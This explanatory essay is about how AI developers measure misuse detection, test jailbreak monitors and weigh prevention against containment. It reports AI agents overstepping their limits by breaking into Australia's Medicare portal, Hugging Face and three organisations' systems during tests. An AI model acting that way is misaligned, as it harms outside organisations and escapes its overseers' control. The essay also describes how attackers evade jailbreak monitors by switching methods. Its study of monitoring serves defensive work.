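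A developer can measure detection most directly by staging breaches. Trusted staff open ordinary accounts and misuse the model as an attacker would, without warning the monitoring team. If the team notices 40 of 50 staged breaches, the detection probability is about 80%. If it also noticed 20 real breaches over the same period, there were probably about 25 in total, so about five went unseen. With only 50 tests, the 95% range for the detection probability is roughly 67% to 89%, which corresponds to anything from two or three unseen breaches to ten. The tests also show how long the team takes to notice a breach.

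A developer can get part of this measurement from tests it already runs. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red-teamers keep their accounts during the main evaluation, but the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results. A separate team works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. The would-be bans also show which attacks the monitoring noticed. However, the red-teamers know they are part of a test and may take more risks than a criminal would.

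Planted breaches measure detection accurately only if they resemble real ones, and staff tend to plant the kinds they already know. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of breaches that use familiar jailbreaks but only 20% of those that use new ones. If half the real breaches use new ones, the monitor catches 50% overall. A team that noticed 20 breaches should then estimate that it missed another 20, but if it had planted only familiar jailbreaks, it would estimate five.

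### Testing with attacks the monitor hasn't met

A partial remedy is to withhold a known attack while building the monitor, then test the monitor on that attack as if it were new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, holding out each of eleven attack methods in turn on four small open models.

Their two monitors use the model's internal activity to check whether any known method would explain the recent prompts. For each prompt, the first monitor calculates how unusual the activity would be under each known method. It averages each method's scores over the last ten prompts and keeps the average for the method that fits best. It raises an alarm if even that method fits badly three times in a row. The second monitor accumulates evidence over the whole sequence, so weak signs can add up.

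In the main test, each sequence had 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from the held-out one. The ten-prompt monitor detected 46% of these switches and the full-history monitor detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that used a single known method, and each did so in fewer than 1% of sequences that switched between two known methods. Detection rates were similar in a shorter version of the test, with only 40 prompts on each side of the switch and looser limits on false alarms. When the monitors detected a switch in that version, the ten-prompt monitor took about nine prompts on average and the full-history monitor about twelve, so an attacker who needs only one answer would usually have it before the alarm.

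Qian and colleagues then added the monitors to two existing safety classifiers, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, every later prompt in the sequence went to stricter review. The table gives the share of originally successful attacks that each combination stopped.

| Classifier | Alone | With ten-prompt monitor | With full-history monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

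The gain of 7 to 10 percentage points required escalating another 8% to 16% of the prompts in these sequences for review, and only five to eight of every 100 extra escalations stopped an attack that would have succeeded. Adding any trigger can only raise the share of attacks stopped, so the table doesn't show that recognising unfamiliar methods uses reviewers' time better than some other rule would.

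Attacks that resembled a known method were the hardest to notice. The detection rate for a held-out method had a correlation of 0.98 with its distance from the nearest known method. If a new attack produces the same pattern of scores as a known one, no monitor that relies on those scores can tell them apart. This matters less if the ordinary classifier already stops the known attack, but a small change to a jailbreak can be enough to get it past a classifier.

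Attackers can also create this resemblance on purpose. When Qian and colleagues switched between new and known methods every twelve prompts, the ten-prompt monitor detected 45% of the new stretches, compared with 8% when they switched every three prompts. Even with the faster switching, it raised an alarm during at least one new stretch in 61% of sequences. They did not test an attacker who could see how close the monitor was to raising an alarm.

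If new methods were as noticeable as the held-out ones, such a monitor would miss between five and twelve for every ten it caught. This estimate is probably optimistic for a real service, because every prompt in the study was an attack, whereas a developer would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Breaches often go undetected because nobody has managed to do this. The study also replayed stored prompts and assumed that stricter review always stops the harmful answer.

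### Buying jailbreaks and watching where people trade them

The fourth method treats the bounties and black-market purchases described earlier as evidence of what people outside the company have found.

Suppose a developer offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and receives no valid claim in six months. If everyone capable of finding one knew about the offer and would accept it, the developer could conclude that finding one takes more than $20,000 worth of work. Prices on illegal markets can also indicate how hard jailbreaks are to find. If sellers ask $5,000 for a working jailbreak in March and $500 in June, jailbreaks have probably become easier to find, though the price may have dropped because buyers moved to another model.

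Each jailbreak obtained this way also lets the developer search its records for earlier use. Suppose it buys ten and finds that people have already used six of them on its model, but its monitor flagged only two of those six. The detection probability for this group is about a third. This estimate comes from real misuse rather than a planted test, and the search also uncovers four jailbreaks that had caused breaches the monitor missed.

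The assumption that traded jailbreaks are typical is probably wrong. A jailbreak that hundreds of people have bought leaves more traces than one that a single group keeps for itself, so the true detection probability may be well below a third. Someone who earns $50,000 a month from a jailbreak also has no reason to claim a $20,000 bounty. More than half of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's collection were still unknown to the public when they studied it, so anyone watching only public channels would have missed them.

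### How long breaches stay hidden

A developer can use the time it took to notice past breaches to estimate how many unseen ones it will notice later. If it has usually noticed only half of its known breaches within two months, and it knows of ten that began two months ago, it can estimate that at least ten more began then that it has yet to find. This estimate leaves out breaches that nobody ever finds.

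Ablon and Bogart estimated that an undisclosed software flaw and its exploit survive for an average of 6.9 years after the first discovery. A quarter last no more than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so the owner of a flaw could use it for nearly all of that time. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that indicated whether it would last a long or short time.

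Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, since developers replace their models every few months and retrain their classifiers more often. A jailbreak used on the developer's servers also leaves a record that someone can search later. The RAND figures are more useful as a warning that, when lifetimes vary this much, the average of the few a developer has measured may be a poor guide to the rest.

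Figures on intruders in company networks come closer to measuring silent breaches, because they count the days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Kutscher attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defences. Mandiant (2026) attributes it largely to a group of intruders who hide in network-edge devices that usually lack standard monitoring. North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, typically went unnoticed for about four months, as long as spies did. These workers have legitimate accounts, so they are perhaps the nearest equivalent to a dishonest user who has passed an AI developer's vetting.

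Over the same year, the share of cases in which organisations found the first evidence themselves rose by nine percentage points. Detection may thus have improved while the typical delay got longer. An old intrusion enters the statistics only when someone finds it, so a developer that starts finding year-old breaches will see its average delay rise. It shouldn't conclude that its monitoring has become worse. Short recorded delays don't prove that monitoring is good either, because records kept for only 30 days can't show a delay of more than 30 days.

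The best-documented detection delays at AI companies come from two sets of incidents in which models acted on their own during internal work. No user was misusing the models, so the incidents are evidence of how late a developer can notice an intrusion, not of how common misuse is.

In the first, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Albanese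 calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate statistics and no individual medical histories, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw it the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

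OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company began this review partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Without that more conspicuous incident, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer. The 54-day delay therefore depended as much on when OpenAI decided to search as on how good its monitoring was.

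The second set of incidents happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company's models broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The first incident was in April and Anthropic disclosed them all in July, about three months or more later. That gap is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice, because a company may investigate for weeks before disclosing an incident.

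Misuse by customers could take longer to find than either of these. A developer can keep complete records of its own tests and read them without invading anyone's privacy, and its models weren't using stolen keys or false identities to avoid being traced. But developers have built much of their misuse monitoring for customer traffic, and may have watched their own tests less closely because they didn't expect an intrusion to start there.

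## How can a developer decide the split in practice?

A developer that wants to put its next engineer on the layer where they would reduce harm most has to compare layers that it measures in different ways. A red team may report that a classifier took 40 hours to break, while a monitoring team reports that it catches four in five planted breaches. The developer can't tell from these figures which team should get the engineer. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues make such results comparable by estimating how long safeguards would delay an attacker, and then how many attackers would give up. AISI, which helped write the safety case, presents it as one path towards safeguard tests that can inform decisions about releasing a model.

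### From red-team hours to added risk

The method starts with experts on the threat, who write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of a dangerous project, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the experts substitute safer ones, and the developer has to show that it trains its safeguards to refuse these as thoroughly as the real ones.

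The red team then tries to get the model to fulfil the requests. Testers can reword a request, split it up or start with the easiest ones. They can also use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately, using the time penalties described earlier. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set in an afternoon, before the daily update fixed the jailbreak, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day because the rest of the project takes time too. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks,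 the updates have little to repair, so the developer can make several variations of each jailbreak and give them to different testers to get a steadier estimate of how much repairs slow an attacker down.

The last step turns time into risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they would persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unguarded version of it. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

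Chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without safeguards

To calculate the yearly risk, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the chance of success, averaged over how long different people would keep trying. The developer does this once for the guarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

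In an invented example, 20 novices a year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers, and those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. With an unguarded model, they make two requests a day and finish in 30 days. Finding a way past safeguards takes another half-day per request. The developer also closes an account every ten requests, and getting a new one takes five days, which adds a further half-day per request. Together, these delays add 60 days.

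| | Days needed | Novices who would persist that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Guarded model | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |
| No model | 120 | 2% | 0.04 |

The guarded model adds 0.06 successful attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. The developer could remove this added risk by making each jailbreak take twice as long to find, which is prevention. Alternatively, it could close accounts twice as often or make them take twice as long to replace, which is mostly containment. Any one of these adds 30 days, bringing the total to 120, so the developer should choose whichever takes the least effort. Beyond that, more effort achieves nothing against this threat, because novices would do just as well without the model.

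### How much warning a developer needs

These figures apply while the safeguards are working, but a published universal jailbreak could suddenly remove most of the 60 days. The hypothetical developer therefore releases a model only if the estimated risk is below a chosen threshold, and it keeps testing the safeguards after release. Before the risk crosses the threshold, it repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for the time this correction takes.

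A month was short enough in the "what if" simulation described earlier, where the risk took three months to cross the threshold. In each run, novices start at random times. When the jailbreak appears, they keep their progress and continue at the unguarded pace. In the invented example, someone with 30 of the 60 answers would need 15 more days instead of 45. The risk rises as these novices finish, and levels off once nearly everyone has had unguarded help from the start.

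If the risk rises steadily at first, a developer can estimate how long it has:

Time to respond = (threshold − starting risk) / rise per week

If the threshold is 1 and the risk rises by 0.3 a week once the safeguards fail, a developer whose risk starts at 0.4 has two weeks to respond. A developer that needs three weeks must start at 0.1 or lower.

| Weeks needed to respond | Highest starting risk that stays within the threshold |
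|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | none |

Prevention gives a developer more time to contain a breach. A developer that starts with a risk of 0.4 and takes three weeks to respond would reach 1.3, which is too high. It could fix this by responding a week sooner or by cutting its starting risk to a quarter. If saving a week takes ten engineers and each halving of the starting risk takes eight, it should work on its response, because cutting the risk to a quarter would take 16.

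Each successive halving of the starting risk also gains less time. Going from 0.4 to 0.2 gains two-thirds of a week, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 gains a third. Even a starting risk of zero would allow just over three weeks, so a developer that needs four weeks has to do something other than lower the starting risk.

One option is to slow the rise. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak leaves the model completely unguarded, but some layers may still work. If identity checks and bans halved the rise to 0.15 a week, a developer starting at 0.4 would have four weeks. A layer that fails for different reasons from the others can therefore be worth having even if it stops little misuse on an ordinary day.

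The developer can instead withdraw access while the repair continues. Suppose the repair takes four weeks and withdrawal stops the rise. A developer that started at 0.4 would have to withdraw the model after two weeks, leaving users without it for another two. A developer that started at 0.1 could wait three weeks, so users would lose access for only one. Effort on prevention therefore also reduces the disruption to legitimate users when a safeguard fails.

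Two plans that stay within the threshold can lead to very different amounts of harm. Suppose the safeguards fail once a year, and the repair immediately returns the risk to its starting level. A developer that starts at 0.4 and responds in two weeks averages a risk of 0.41 over the year. One that starts at 0.1 and responds in three weeks averages 0.13, although both peak at the threshold of 1. If the two plans take similar effort, the developer should choose the lower starting risk, because the risk stays at its starting level for most of the year.

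Response time starts when the safeguards fail, even if no one has noticed. A developer that takes two weeks to learn of a jailbreak and one week to fix it has a response time of three weeks. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response in drills before release. An announced drill measures only the repair time, so the developer should start some drills without telling the monitoring team.

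### How far to trust the estimate

Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious guesses but warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

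Small changes in these guesses can greatly change the estimated risk. If 10% of the novices in the example would persist for 90 days, rather than 5%, the guarded model would lead to 0.20 successful attacks a year, and the added risk would be 0.16 instead of 0.06. This percentage would probably be hard to measure well, because few people attempt such attacks and those who do are unlikely to take part in research.

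Errors like this matter less for dividing effort than for deciding whether to release the model. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk under every plan, so getting them wrong doesn't change which improvement removes the most risk per engineer. The guess about persistence doesn't change the ranking either when two improvements would add the same number of days to an attacker's work. But all of these guesses affect the estimate of how close the risk is to the threshold, and therefore how quickly the developer has to respond. The ranking of improvements is probably more reliable than the estimate of the remaining risk.

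The restriction to novices is harder to overcome. The safety case works only if experts first establish that the model can't add much risk in any other way, such as by helping a skilled group, and this becomes harder to argue as models improve. The calculation also assumes that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time. An extra 60 days of work would discourage most people working alone, but a team of 20 could share it and finish in three days. A developer worried about groups like the one behind the 2025 hacking campaign would need a second estimate, with different requests and a stronger red team, which might lead to a different split.

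It is uncertain whether a red team resembles real attackers, even when those attackers are novices. Testers have some advantages over novices. The developer hires them for their skill, they can start with the easiest requests, and they learn at once whether an answer is right, whereas a novice might find out only when an experiment fails. But testers can't break the law, so experts have to guess how much faster a criminal would replace a banned account. Testers also try less hard when they get bored, and those who own shares in the developer may hold back to avoid delaying a release. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers for results, excluding anyone with a stake in the company and dropping the weakest performers.

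Even well-paid testers are few compared with the users of a public model, but automation may help. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. It set the goal because it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and bounty hunters are only substitutes for real attackers.

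The gap that matters most for dividing effort is probably the jailbreak that the developer never learns of. The red team in the safety case keeps searching the internet and black markets, so it should find a published jailbreak about as soon as a novice would. It is much less likely to find one that a group keeps to itself. In the earlier example, ten weeks without noticing a jailbreak would raise the risk from 0.1 to 3.1, or from 0.4 to 3.4, unless it levelled off first, so the lower starting risk would make hardly any difference. A private jailbreak would raise the risk more slowly, since fewer people could use it, but the developer would still need to find it sooner or have layers that keep working even when a breach goes undetected. When the developer estimates its response time, it should therefore include how long breaches stay hidden, which it can partly measure by planting some itself.

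### What developers disclose

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, though for a different problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for the company's own training runs and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

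OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes which protections the company relies on at each stage of a model's life. The four kinds are alignment, sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems), blocking safeguards and monitoring. During research, the company mainly keeps models in sandboxes. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, the company has to protect against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

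The emphasis changes because a sandbox is useful only while the model can do its work inside it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff may give an internal model access to the wider internet, workplace chat and the company's code, and that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors most internal and external uses. This account shows which layers matter most at each stage but not how many people or chips each one gets.

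OpenAI has also disclosed that its Control Room system, which covers research jobs but not customers' use, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Raj reports that the company is trying to reduce this to zero. But OpenAI allows an hour for raising an alert and ruling out a false alarm, so faster detection would usually save more time than a faster halt. Repairs take much longer. When a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

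Anthropic's largest known reallocation of staff began in early April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, although the company described it only on 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Setting such criteria in advance is a sensible way to stop temporary work from ending too early or continuing out of habit.

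This work mostly protected Anthropic's own systems. For example, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Concentrating on prevention makes sense for weights, because a developer can do almost nothing to contain the damage once they are stolen. But a company can move 150 engineers and still leave its weakest route almost as open as before. Anthropic overlooked the tests that outside companies ran on its models, where Claude broke into three organisations' systems. It found that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection in those tests, the configuration of the test environment.

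Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before launch, which bears more directly on misuse. It doesn't say how many people that involved, or how many of them worked on blocking classifiers and how many on analysing patterns of misuse afterwards. A spokesperson said more broadly that hundreds of employees assess risks and fix weaknesses, according to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic was offering $200,000 to $250,000 a year for specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, which gives some idea of what scarce expertise costs.

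The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale doesn't state how much the company spends on safety research, and that Anthropic calls the returns on its safety investments unclear. In a separate post, Anthropic said that 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July 2026. That figure doesn't separate research on misuse from research on models that might act harmfully by themselves.

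Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and both figures cover the same work, safety received about $360 million of that. Classifiers that check customers' requests would probably come under the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers. They would account for roughly $445 million of it if they added 23% to the computing power needed, as Anthropic's first design did, or about $24 million if they added 1%, and the published accounts are consistent with either figure.

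No AI developer appears to publish a breakdown of its effort by safeguard layer. Even a complete breakdown would not show how well the safeguards work, since a large monitoring team may still take weeks to notice a breach. Outsiders could judge the split better if developers published how far below their risk threshold they start, how fast they expect the risk to rise after a failure, and how long they took to respond in unannounced drills.
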